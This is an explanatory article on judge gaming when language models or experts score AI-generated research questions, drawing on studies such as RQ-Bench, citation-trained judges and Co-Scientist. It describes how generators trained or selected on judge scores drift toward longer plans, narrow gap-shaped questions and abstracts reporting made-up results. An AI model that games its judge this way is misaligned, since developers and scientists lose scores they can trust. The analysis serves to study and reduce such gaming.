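# Judge gaming when research questions and problem formulations are scored by models or experts

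## What a problem formulation is and how it gets scored

AI systems built on large language models now propose research questions as well as help to answer them. A single run can produce thousands of candidates, more than any scientist will read, so developers use a judge to rate them for qualities such as novelty and importance. A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to give scores, and an expert judge is a human specialist. Developers use the ratings to choose which questions to keep and, in some systems, to train the generator, the model that writes the questions. Judge gaming occurs when this selection or training raises scores without a matching rise in the value of the questions' content, whether or not anyone intends it.

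### Gap, question, idea, plan

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) distinguishes four things that researchers often group together as "ideas". A gap is a missing piece in the literature, such as an untested assumption or an unresolved disagreement. A research question identifies something to investigate without committing to a method or an answer. An idea is a proposed method or approach for answering the question. A plan also lays out the experiments, comparisons and cost.

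An example from *SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) illustrates all four. It comes from bandit theory, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Theorists measure an algorithm by its regret, the total payoff it loses compared with always choosing the best option. By 2002 they had a popular algorithm whose regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, the best possible rate. The proof assumed that payoffs stay within fixed bounds.

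The gap was that nobody knew what happens with heavy-tailed payoffs, where a rare value can be large enough to distort an average. The research question was how slowly regret can grow with such payoffs. The idea, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues worked out in 2012, was to replace the ordinary average with a robust estimator, which a few extreme values cannot change much. A plan would list the theorem to prove, the older algorithms to compare with the new one in simulation, the result that would count against the idea, and the number of weeks the work should take.

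A problem formulation states what should be investigated and what would count as progress, before anyone chooses a method. The research question is its shortest form. A fuller formulation of the heavy-tail problem would replace the assumption of bounded payoffs with a specific weaker one and name the goal, which would be either an algorithm with a proved growth rate or a proof that no algorithm can beat some rate. It would not mention robust estimators, because they are a method.

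The distinction matters because most published scores are for ideas or plans. In *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model judge scores complete plans, including their budgets, on twelve scales from 1 to 5. One scale covers whether the plan turns its topic into a bounded, answerable question, and another covers the novelty of the problem. The rest cover other qualities, such as the novelty of the method and the cost of computing. The overall score is the plain average of the twelve, so an extra point for the novelty of the problem raises it by only about 0.08, which makes a plan's overall score weak evidence about its research question.

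### Why there is no answer key

A problem formulation can't be checked the way a sum or a computer program can, partly because the same papers support many good questions. For example, Sinhahajari and colleagues reconstructed questions that later published papers had taken from DeepSeek-R1, a paper on teaching language models to reason through reinforcement learning. One was how a model could save computation by compressing its intermediate reasoning into compact internal states. Another was which parts of the training algorithm account for its success, and whether some are unnecessary. A third was whether a simpler method, which filters the training problems, could do as well. A system that read DeepSeek-R1 and proposed a different question would not be wrong just because its question differed from these.

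The other difficulty is that outcomes take a long time to appear. Ten years passed between the 2002 bandit algorithm and the first good answer for heavy tails, and theorists were still refining that answer in 2021. A question that nobody takes up never produces an outcome. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect to collect over an unlimited future, though in practice the count has to stop after a finite period. A formulation has no citations until someone has done the work and written the paper, and by then the count also reflects the method, the results and the writing.

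### How judges score

A judge can score items one at a time (pointwise) or compare two and pick the better (pairwise). Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, use both methods to test how well models judge the novelty of research ideas written as abstracts. For pointwise scoring, they call the same model three times to decide whether an idea meets the standard of a leading AI conference, and take the majority verdict. For pairwise scoring, they make six calls per pair, three with each idea shown first. The idea that wins more calls wins the comparison, and a three-three split is a tie.

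The judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Sinhahajari and colleagues use one that scores research questions from 0 to 3 on three main scales: originality, how well the question addresses a gap, and non-obviousness. Their judge compares each question only with the background papers it is given. A top mark for originality therefore means only that the framing is absent from those papers, and someone in the field may already have thought of it.

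Expert judges work in a similar way. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 79 natural language processing researchers to review full project proposals with step-by-step experiment plans. The reviewers scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall merit from 1 to 10, and gave written reasons for every score except overall merit. Si and colleagues concede that even experts find such judgements hard.

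Many developers prefer comparisons to scores. Tong and colleagues argue that no objective, universal criterion exists for scoring a lone idea, while both people and models can more easily judge which of two is better. To turn comparisons into a ranking, developers run tournaments. Si and colleagues used the Swiss system from chess, which pairs proposals with similar records, and gave each winner a point in each of five rounds. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which keeps a running Elo rating, also from chess, for every scientific hypothesis it generates. A model judge settles the matches through a simulated scientific debate.

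*Ideation Arena* (2026) applies the same kind of rating to votes by human experts, though there the ratings belong to the models that wrote the ideas. If competitors *i* and *j* have strengths *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, the formula puts the probability that *i* wins at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Equal strengths give even odds, and a lead of one unit gives the stronger side about a 73 per cent chance of winning. The computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes.

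Ratings of this kind are relative, so the best idea in a poor batch still ranks first. *DeepQuest* (2026), a system that ranks hypotheses about Alzheimer's disease by comparing them in groups of five, treats its final scores only as relative priorities. Experts in *Ideation Arena* can vote "Both Bad", but the main rating counts that vote as a draw, just like a tie between two excellent ideas.

### A rubric for formulations alone

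Gharat and Komiyama wrote one of the few rubrics that don't score the method. Their system, SGHA, searches a few hundred papers on a topic for patterns, such as several methods failing under the same condition, and turns these into problem formulations. They prompt the judge to act as a strict, skeptical senior reviewer who assesses the problem statement and ignores the quality of any attached project plan. They also forbid it to use outside knowledge or check novelty against the literature.

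The judge gives ten scores, each from 0 to 10. A 5 means a plausible idea with important assumptions or definitions missing, a 7 a strong formulation with clear structure, and a 10 one that is close to research-ready. A careful outsider could check some of the criteria from the text, but others require knowledge of the field.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Can the text alone settle it? |
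|---|---|---|
| Problem-definition clarity | A clear problem, not a broad topic | Yes |
| Technical specificity | Concrete objects, settings, metrics or target results | Yes, though not whether they are the right ones |
| Well-posedness | Enough structure to study or refine | Partly; a hidden contradiction may take an expert to spot |
| Assumption-boundary clarity | A statement of which assumptions hold, change or are missing | Yes |
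| Formalizability | A plausible route to a theorem, benchmark or other formal target | Partly; it depends on the tools the field has |
| Nontriviality | More than "apply X to Y" or a small robustness check | No, beyond the crudest cases |
| Scope control | One focused problem, not many loosely related concepts | Mostly |
| Source-grounded specificity | Ties to the supplied evidence | Whether ties exist, yes; whether they are accurate takes the source papers |
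| Ambiguity hygiene | Explicit mention of missing definitions and caveats | Whether the list exists, yes; whether it is complete, no |
| Overall formulation quality | The judge's general impression, not an average of the rest | Only in part |

The list includes neither importance nor novelty. Gharat and Komiyama state that the scores do not establish external novelty, theoretical correctness or future impact. For example, the heavy-tail problem was an open question in 2011, and Bubeck and colleagues largely answered it in 2012. A judge that follows the instructions has no grounds for scoring a formulation of it written today differently from the same formulation written in 2011.

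The rubric also caps some scores. A formulation with no section on assumptions can score at most 6 for well-posedness, and one with no grounding in sources can score at most 4 for source-grounded specificity. These caps stop a judge from rewarding missing content, but even a section with little of value is enough to remove the cap.

Five model judges compared 15 formulations from SGHA with 15 ideas from AI Scientist-v2, an earlier system running on a stronger model, Claude Opus. The overall averages were close, at 5.99 for SGHA and 5.84 for AI Scientist-v2. SGHA's largest leads were in source grounding (7.43 against 2.97) and ambiguity hygiene (7.61 against 3.57), while AI Scientist-v2 led on clarity, technical specificity, nontriviality and scope. SGHA is designed to list ambiguities in every formulation, and AI Scientist-v2 has no field for them. The list is useful to a researcher who takes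 up the problem, but the scores don't show how much of SGHA's lead in ambiguity hygiene comes from better questions rather than from the extra field.

The substance of a formulation is what it asks and the value of answering it. Its presentation is everything that can change while the substance stays fixed, such as length, tone, confidence and claims of novelty. Si and colleagues tried to hold presentation constant by having a language model rewrite every proposal, human or machine-made, in one style. In a small test afterwards, experts could tell the two kinds apart only half the time, no better than chance.

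### How a score becomes a target

The simpler way to use a judge is best-of-n selection. The generator writes *n* candidates, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the top one or few without changing the generator. The winner is the candidate with the highest sum of real merit and judge error, so selection favours whatever the judge overrates. Si and colleagues had a model write 4,000 short ideas on each topic and removed near-duplicates, which left about 5 per cent, or 200. They expanded these into proposals and used the Swiss tournament to pick the ones human reviewers would see. Co-Scientist repeats the cycle, using feedback from its tournament to revise old hypotheses and write new ones.

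Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-reward attempts more likely. Over many repetitions, the model shifts toward whatever earns reward. In mathematics, the reward can come from checking the answer. Research ideas have no answer to check, so Tong and colleagues first trained a judge on pairs of published papers, matched by field and year, to predict which of the two had drawn more citations. They then gave a generator the title and abstract of a paper and had it write a group of follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven receives 5/7, or about 0.71. The algorithm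 then makes the generator more likely to produce ideas like those that scored above the group average.

Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half, regardless of the ideas' quality. The reward shows how the judge ranks the generator's attempts against each other, but not whether the group as a whole has improved. Each idea also includes a proposed method, so training optimizes the question and the method together.

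Selecting among a generator's outputs leaves the generator itself unchanged, whereas training affects everything it writes afterwards, including outputs that no judge scores.

### Bias and gaming

Judge bias is a systematic effect on the score from something other than the quality being judged. It can exist without anyone exploiting it. For example, some model judges tend to favour an item because of its position in a pair, so Sternlicht and colleagues show every pair in both orders. A generator cannot exploit this bias because the evaluator sets the order.

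Length is different because the generator controls it. Suppose a judge gives longer formulations an extra half point. If a scientist submits one formulation and reads the score, the score is biased but has not been gamed. Gaming appears when a developer uses the same biased judge to select or train. If the developer generates a hundred formulations and keeps the top scorer, that formulation will tend to be long, and part of its high score will come from the extra half point. If the developer trains the generator on the scores, the generator will learn to write longer formulations.

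Gaming does not even need a systematic bias. A judge whose errors are pure chance will still overrate some candidates, and selection will tend to find them. To show that gaming has happened, an investigator needs some measure of substance that does not come from the judge, and for formulations such a measure is hard to find. Much of the disagreement about judge scores comes down to what could serve as one. The main positions are these:

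- Judge scores, from a model that has learned what scientists value, are good enough to optimize against, and generators that train or select on them will propose better questions.
- Judge scores reward the look of a good question, and a generator that optimizes against them will learn the look.
- Only later outcomes, such as what researchers find when they pursue a question, can tell whether it was worth asking.

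## The case for training and selecting on judge scores

Experts cannot score research questions as fast as models produce them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had machine learning experts compare pairs of research plans, allotting 45 minutes to each pair, so 300 comparisons took 225 hours. Training needs far more comparisons. Tong and colleagues had their generator write eight ideas from each of 4,000 papers. Comparing every pair of ideas from the same paper means 28 comparisons per paper, or 112,000 for one pass through all the papers. At 45 minutes each, these would take one expert about 42 years of full-time work.

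Supporters of judge scores also argue that comparing is easier than creating, so a judge can be useful without being able to do the work itself. A reviewer who couldn't design a clinical trial may still notice that one proposal has a control group and the other doesn't. Goel and colleagues draw a parallel with academic supervisors, who criticize a student's plan before anyone runs an experiment. Developers can make judging even easier by giving the judge information that the generator lacks.

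Nor does the judge have to be right every time. Goel and colleagues accept imperfect scores so long as they are "directionally correct", and a short calculation shows why that can be enough. Suppose a judge picks the better of two ideas with probability *p*, and its mistakes are random. In a group of *G* ideas, one that is truly better than *k* of the others can expect to win this share of its comparisons:

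$$(1-p) + (2p-1)\,\frac{k}{G-1}$$

If a judge compares eight ideas in pairs and is right 70 per cent of the time, the best idea wins 70 per cent of its comparisons on average and the worst wins 30 per cent. Any single verdict may be wrong, but over thousands of such groups the better ideas earn more reward, and training moves the generator toward them. This works even if the judge is right only 55 per cent of the time, although progress is slower.

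The calculation fails if the judge has a bias that the generator can exploit, because more comparisons will not cancel the error. So whether a judge's scores are safe to optimize against depends on what its wrong verdicts have in common, as well as on its accuracy.

### A judge trained on citations

To train their citation judge, Tong and colleagues collected 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024 and formed 720,341 pairs. They matched the papers in each pair by subfield and date because raw citation counts favour older papers and larger fields. One paper in each pair had to have at least eight more citations than the other, and the difference had to be at least 30 per cent of the higher count. About five in six pairs come from physics.

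The judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. During training it makes eight attempts at each pair. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0.

Tong and colleagues tested the trained judges on 1,000 pairs of papers held out of training, whose citation counts differed by at least 32 and at least 50 per cent. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25 per cent and always picking the first paper scores zero. Training raised a judge with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from 58.1 to 77.3 per cent, and one with 30 billion from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no special training, reached 81.6 per cent. The larger judge's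 lead over GPT-5.4 is 11 pairs in 1,000, about the size of the sampling error. The larger judge's advantage is mainly practical, since a research group can run a model of that size on its own machines.

The judge also did well on newer papers. The larger judge scored 83.1 per cent on 904 pairs from 2025, after its training data ends, against 71.7 per cent for the same model before training. Some of those papers might have been in the underlying model's original training data, so Tong and colleagues also tested 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after that model's release. Training raised accuracy on these from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent. The citation counts date from July 2026, when the oldest of the 2025 papers had been out for about 18 months, so these tests measure early citations and would count a paper that becomes influential later as a loser.

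Further tests make it less likely that the judge merely detects famous authors or fashionable subfields. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points when both papers in a pair came from the same computer scientist, and when the two abstracts were on closely similar topics. The larger judge also improved, from 76.8 to 88.5 per cent, at predicting which of two submissions to a machine learning conference reviewers had scored higher. A version trained only on computer science improved in physics and mathematics too. On 160 pairs of biology preprints the gain was smaller, from 65.0 to 70.6 per cent.

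Most of these tests use pairs that are far apart in quality. The conference pairs, for instance, come from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions. During generator training, the judge ranks eight ideas that one model has written about one paper, and these are likely to be much closer in quality. Nobody can measure its accuracy on these ideas, because they have no citations.

The published abstracts that the judge reads also differ greatly from problem formulations, because they describe the method and results as well as the question. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly predicts that Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models will draw more citations than a paper on extracting information from documents. Its written reasons include Google's brand and the media attention such reports receive, neither of which has any bearing on the value of a research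 question. To learn how well such a judge would do on formulations, someone would have to remove the methods and results from the abstracts and test it again.

### What happened to the generator

For the second stage, Tong and colleagues used the smaller judge, the one with 77.3 per cent accuracy, to train two generators. The starting points were highly cited papers from January to July 2025, and the instructions asked for a follow-up idea with "high academic value and potential impact", written as a title and abstract. The reward was each idea's win rate in the round-robin within its group:

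$$R_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}}{G-1}$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward for idea *i*, *G* is the number of ideas in the group, and *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the judge prefers idea *i* to idea *j* and 0 otherwise.

Tong and colleagues compared the larger generator's ideas with those of the same model before training. Three strong models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on each pair. The trained generator won 81.5 per cent of the time on 200 new papers from the same months and 83.0 per cent on 200 papers from later in 2025. Against ideas from the three voting models themselves, its average win rate was 54.2 per cent, up from 30.3 per cent before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost more often than it won against Gemini 3 Pro.

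No human rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The three voting models received the same instruction that the judge had received in training, which was to say which of two papers would be cited more. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that its majority vote picks the more-cited of two published papers 84.4 per cent of the time. That accuracy supports the panel's verdicts on published abstracts, but it is weaker evidence for its verdicts on text from a model trained to win the same comparison. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may not fully reflect the ideas' potential impact, and they suggest implementing some of the ideas as a next step.

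As a control, Tong and colleagues trained the larger generator again with the small judge in its original state, before it had learned from citation data. That generator still beat its untrained self 73.0 per cent of the time on the first set of papers. If an even split means no improvement, the control achieved 23 of the 31.5 points gained with the citation-trained judge. This result fits the argument that a weak judge is good enough if its scores push the generator in the right direction, but it fits equally well with the possibility that language models all score a certain kind of abstract highly, so that a generator trained with one as judge will do well with any other. A panel of language models cannot distinguish these explanations.

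The printed examples show what changed with training. One starting paper found that a common form of reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do. Before training, the generator proposed making the model's answers more varied in advance. After training, it proposed a bonus for exploring answers the model is uncertain about. Both proposals address the same problem and differ only in method. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the second partly because it was "better-branded". In another example, the question itself changed from how a financial model should cope with missing data to how it should adapt to live markets. GPT-5.2 cited current interest in the topic as one reason for its vote.

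All the printed abstracts, from before and after training, also report successful experiments that never took place. The generator was instructed to write a typical academic abstract, which would report results. The judge therefore scored made-up findings along with the question and the method. This is another reason not to treat the win rates as scores for formulations.

### Rubrics taken from finished papers

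A judge trained on citations applies the same learned preference to every task. Goel and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, instead gave the judge a different list of requirements for each task. A language model read each published paper and wrote down its research goal, up to fifteen features that any valid plan would need, and a summary of what the authors did. A second model cut the list of features to the ten best. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine learning papers, and the team built similar sets from medical papers and from recent preprints in eight subjects.

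One goal asks for an automated way to rewrite software tools' documentation so that language models can use the tools better. Some of its rubric items restate constraints in the goal, such as full automation. Others add requirements that the goal leaves out, such as that the plan should explore a wide range of uses for each tool and have a rule for deciding when to stop revising.

The generator is given only the goal, while the judge is also given the rubric and a summary of the authors' solution. This makes the judge's task easier, because it can check a plan for ten named features, while the generator has to work out what a good plan would contain. Goel and colleagues could therefore use a copy of the generator, frozen before training began, as the judge. For each rubric item, the judge lists any of seven general faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness, an overlooked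 flaw or unnecessary cost. The item counts only if the list is empty, and the reward is the share of items that count.

In early experiments, the plans grew much longer during training. Goel and colleagues explain that a longer plan is more likely to touch on any given rubric item and that model judges tend to favour longer text. They capped the final plan at 750 words but let the model reason at any length beforehand. A plan over the limit loses a full point, and since the rubric can award at most one point, it can never earn a positive reward. The cap removed the easiest way to raise the score without improving the plan, but it did not control the plan's content. The researchers also used an early version of the model, from before its scores began to diverge from those of a stronger judge.

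They then tested that version with 25 experts who had played no part in the reward, from graduate students to senior practitioners. The experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 machine learning goals, with three experts to each goal, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70 per cent of comparisons. Where all three agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the earlier plan for 2. The average mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

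| Criterion | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Predicted research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The study by Goel and colleagues is the best evidence for optimizing against judge scores, because experts who had not supplied the reward confirmed most of the improvement. The experts also found a limit to the improvement, since training had made the plans more complicated as well as more thorough. The researchers suspect that the judge was poor at recognizing needless cost and effort. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only predict how they would turn out.

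For medicine and the recent preprints, Goel and colleagues used a jury of three stronger models, whose judgements showed relative improvements of 12 to 22 per cent across fields. When such a jury repeated the experts' comparisons, its agreement with the experts was 0.297 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that level of agreement, the jury is useful over many plans but unreliable for any particular one.

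Another result shows how much the rubric score depends on the write-up. Goel and colleagues scored model-written summaries of what the papers' authors had done, and these satisfied only 24.1 per cent of the rubric items, while a small generator with 4 billion parameters reached 29.7 per cent after training. Goel and colleagues explain that the summaries left out important details. Still, a vague account of research that worked and passed peer review can score below a detailed plan that nobody has tried.

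None of this training teaches a model to choose a research question. In Goel and colleagues' system, the generator receives the problem formulation as input, and the score measures how well a plan serves it. They explicitly leave judgements of novelty and value to the human researchers who formulate the problem.

### Ranking by tournament in Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist uses its judge to select and revise hypotheses without training the underlying model. Each new hypothesis enters a tournament with a rating of 1200. Gottweis and colleagues designed the system to favour matches between similar hypotheses and to prioritize the newest and highest-rated ones. One component writes variants of the top-rated hypotheses, which must earn their own ratings in the tournament. Another summarizes recurring criticisms from the tournament debates and adds them to the instructions for the next round.

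Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), an article accompanying the system's publication in *Nature*, compares this "tournament of ideas" to the methods behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. It adds that most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against the scientific literature and data. Go differs in that its rules, rather than a model judge, determine the winner.

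Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses for 203 research goals, most of them in biomedicine. They divided each run into ten successive parts and found that both the best rating and the average of the top ten kept rising to the end. On 15 difficult goals set by biomedical experts, the system's hypotheses also overtook the experts' best guesses in the ratings. Gottweis and colleagues point out that all these ratings come from the system's own judge. The system writes later hypotheses with the judge's earlier criticisms in its instructions, so ratings would rise whether the hypotheses were getting better or only fitting the judge more closely.

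Gottweis and colleagues checked the judge against known answers by running Co-Scientist on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4 per cent of the questions. So a higher rating is evidence that an answer is correct, at least where a correct answer exists.

The human check was small, covering 11 of the 15 goals. The experts who had set those goals ranked outputs from Co-Scientist and three other models without knowing which system produced each. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but ranking four systems at random would give an average of 2.5. Its mean marks were 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues call for further studies before anyone draws a reliable conclusion.

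Laboratory tests gave firmer results. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked suggestions for reusing existing drugs and chose five to test. Three of the five suppressed leukaemia cells in culture. Gottweis and colleagues then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It suppressed one line of leukaemia cells at an eighteenth of the dose that non-cancerous control cells needed, although two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the controls. In a separate study of liver scarring, drugs aimed at two of three proposed targets reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue.

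In a third case, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how a family of mobile genetic elements spreads across many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not published it. Co-Scientist took two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched their discovery that the elements attach to the tails of different viruses.

These results show that the system can produce hypotheses that survive a test. They are weaker evidence that higher-rated hypotheses are more likely to succeed, because the tested hypotheses came from the top of the list and, in the drug and liver studies, experts had also selected them. A direct test of the ranking would include some low-rated hypotheses and compare success rates. Scientists also supplied all the questions, so the experiments tested only Co-Scientist's proposed answers.

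### What anchors the scores

A judge has an anchor when something outside it can show that a score was wrong. Tong and colleagues anchored their judge to the citations of published papers, Goel and colleagues used requirements from completed research, and Gottweis and colleagues could compare a few top-ranked hypotheses with experiments. A new problem formulation has none of these anchors when a judge first scores it.

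A citation judge can still score a bare research question by extending what it learned from published abstracts, but its accuracy on such questions is unknown. A rubric judge would have to use general criteria, and an experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that this would make training less effective. Their smallest generator satisfied 12.0 per cent of rubric items before training. Training with both the paper-specific rubrics and the general guidelines raised this to 29.7 per cent, while training with the guidelines alone raised it to 20.9 per cent, about half the gain. The comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the final test used the kind of paper-specific rubrics that only the first version had trained on.

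Developers could instead base the rubric on a real paper's research question, but the judge would then mark down other good questions that the same background supports.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with the ideas that human research communities pursued in four areas. The models reached only 18 per cent of the human level. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals below human papers from 2026, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which is a reason to be careful about trusting a judge's score on a question without precedent.

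The same study's findings are more favorable to AI formulations than to AI proposals as a whole. Zhong and colleagues found that the models could take up a community's tasks and methods, and that their main weakness was in turning a direction into a concrete approach, which comes after the problem formulation. However, the experts rated complete proposals, so their scores don't show how they would have rated the questions alone.

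Novelty is the only quality of a new formulation that a judge can already check against an outside reference, the published literature. Gottweis and colleagues tested this with ideas from published papers, which should score low for novelty. Co-Scientist's reviewing component gave these ideas an average of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. A search can show that someone has already asked a question, but it doesn't provide a comparable check on how much the answer would matter.

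## The case that model judges reward the look of a good question

A question may also be missing from the literature because nobody thought it worth asking. Critics of judge scores argue that models are poor at detecting this. In their view, a model judge gives credit for the form of a research gap, such as a limitation in earlier work followed by a precise question about removing it. A specialist may see the same question as a small variation on the earlier work that any careful reader could have proposed.

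Researchers usually justify a paper by pointing to a gap in earlier work, so language models have plenty of examples of this kind of justification to learn from. A generator can write one for almost any paper, and a judge can recognize one without knowing whether the gap matters. To assess whether it matters, a judge needs to know what the field has already tried and what an answer would make possible.

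The main evidence for this view is RQ-Bench, a benchmark Sinhahajari and colleagues built to test judges on research questions without a method attached. It therefore applies more directly to problem formulations than studies of full ideas or plans do.

### How RQ-Bench works

Sinhahajari and colleagues started with about 200,000 computer science papers from 2025 and early 2026. They kept the most-cited tenth of each subfield, and of those only the papers that had appeared at a conference or in a journal. Language models then worked backwards from each paper to the questions behind it:

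1. Qwen3.5 picked out the earlier works that had most influenced the paper, either as inspiration or as competitors.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the paper's main idea and contributions.
3. Gemini 3 Flash inferred which gaps in the earlier works the paper had addressed.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the gaps and contributions into research questions.

This produced 1,434 questions from 746 papers. Human checkers examined 50 of the questions and agreed every time that the paper addressed the question. These "authors' questions" give the judges something to compare with.

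The researchers then gave six generators the text of the earlier works but not the later paper, and had each list gaps and write five questions. The generators usually found the right topic but wrote a different question about it. Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on three criteria. GPT-5.5 was the strongest generator, and the table gives its average highest score among the five questions when the judges scored each question alone.

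| Criterion | What earns 0 | What earns 3 | GPT-5.5's best of five | Authors' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | A paraphrase of something in the earlier works | A framing absent from the earlier works | 2.79 | 2.03 |
| Gap addressing | Established content | A substantive, central gap | 2.98 | 1.98 |
| Non-obviousness | The standard next experiment | A striking angle that the earlier works don't hint at | 2.08 | 1.55 |

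Sinhahajari and colleagues also had the judges score the authors' question and a generator's five questions side by side. The generator won if both judges scored its best question higher than the authors' question. On non-obviousness, GPT-5.5 won 27.2 per cent of the time when questions were scored alone and 49.1 per cent when they were scored side by side. Its losses hardly changed, at about 14 per cent, so nearly all the new wins had been ties.

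Most of this rise came from Gemini's verdicts. With Gemini as judge, GPT-5.5's win rate rose from 44.5 to 79.3 per cent. With DeepSeek as judge, it rose from 43.3 to 53.3 per cent, though on originality it fell from 56.7 to 51.4 per cent.

### What the experts preferred

High scores alone don't prove the judges wrong, because GPT-5.5's questions might have been better. To check, Sinhahajari and colleagues asked two specialists to compare the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one in 50 cases from machine learning and language processing. The specialists didn't know which question was which, and they used the same rubric for non-obviousness as the model judges.

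| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

One case began with the paper on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. GPT-5.5's question was what changes "are required for AlphaZero to learn strong shogi play under the entering-king rule", which covers games where a king has reached the opponent's side of the board. A later paper's question was how to build tree search, AlphaZero's way of looking ahead, into "the reinforcement learning process of large language models". Both experts preferred the later paper's question, and both model judges preferred GPT-5.5's.

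The shogi question is precise and answerable, but the answer would mainly interest people who work on computer shogi. The authors' question applies a technique from board games to a different kind of system. The experts similarly complained that many of the generated questions copied the structure of a research gap but were narrow and too close to the earlier papers.

The two experts did not reject every generated question. In a case based on DeepSeek-R1, both preferred GPT-5.5's question, which was whether supervising the safety of a model's intermediate reasoning could reduce harmful content without hurting its answers. The authors' question was which parts of the training algorithm account for its success.

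An expert and a model judge reached the same verdict on only 22 to 40 per cent of pairs, depending on which two are compared. The percentages in the table imply that chance alone would produce agreement of about 19 to 36 per cent, so the low agreement does not show that the models were reversing the experts' judgements. The models differed from the experts mainly in having a small, fairly uniform preference for generated questions.

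### Narrowness

A source-bound question stays close to one earlier paper, dataset or metric and opens no wider line of work. Sinhahajari and colleagues first looked for this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a computer compare the meanings of texts. They expected the generated questions to be closer to the earlier papers, but the authors' questions were closer. Similarity was 0.61 for the authors' questions and 0.59 for GPT-5.5's on one measure, and 0.54 and 0.46 on another. The experts had therefore noticed something other than simple similarity of meaning.

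The researchers then had the two model judges score source-boundedness directly. A question about a broader problem gets 0, and one that tests, tunes or modifies the earlier paper's own contribution gets 3. The researchers told the judges to ignore whether the question was good or novel. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while the least source-bound of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.17.

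The judges can detect narrowness when prompted to look for it, but they don't seem to count it against a question's novelty. In the 50 cases that the experts saw, Gemini rated GPT-5.5's question less obvious and the authors' question less source-bound, each 82 per cent of the time.

The generators' instructions partly caused the narrowness. They required every question to be specific and answerable, to address a listed gap and to introduce no themes from outside the supplied papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues removed these requirements and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a new set of questions. The table shows the Gemini judge's average scores, using the best of the five generated questions on each criterion.

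| Criterion | Original prompt | Revised prompt | Authors' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-boundedness (lower is broader) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Originality | 2.39 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Non-obviousness | 1.81 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Gap addressing | 2.96 | 2.95 | 2.01 |

The new questions were as broad as the authors', and the judge marked them down to about the same level for originality and non-obviousness. In another blind test of 50 pairs, the experts agreed that the questions had become broader but still preferred the authors' questions in 62 and 56 per cent of cases.

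### What a generator would learn from these scores

Sinhahajari and colleagues did not train a generator on the scores, but their results suggest what one would learn. If the reward were the sum of the three novelty scores, which the judge also uses to rank questions in the side-by-side test, questions from the original prompt would score 7.16, those from the revised prompt 6.31, and the authors' questions 5.32. The totals for generated questions are somewhat higher than a single question would get, because the best score on each criterion may come from a different one of the five questions.

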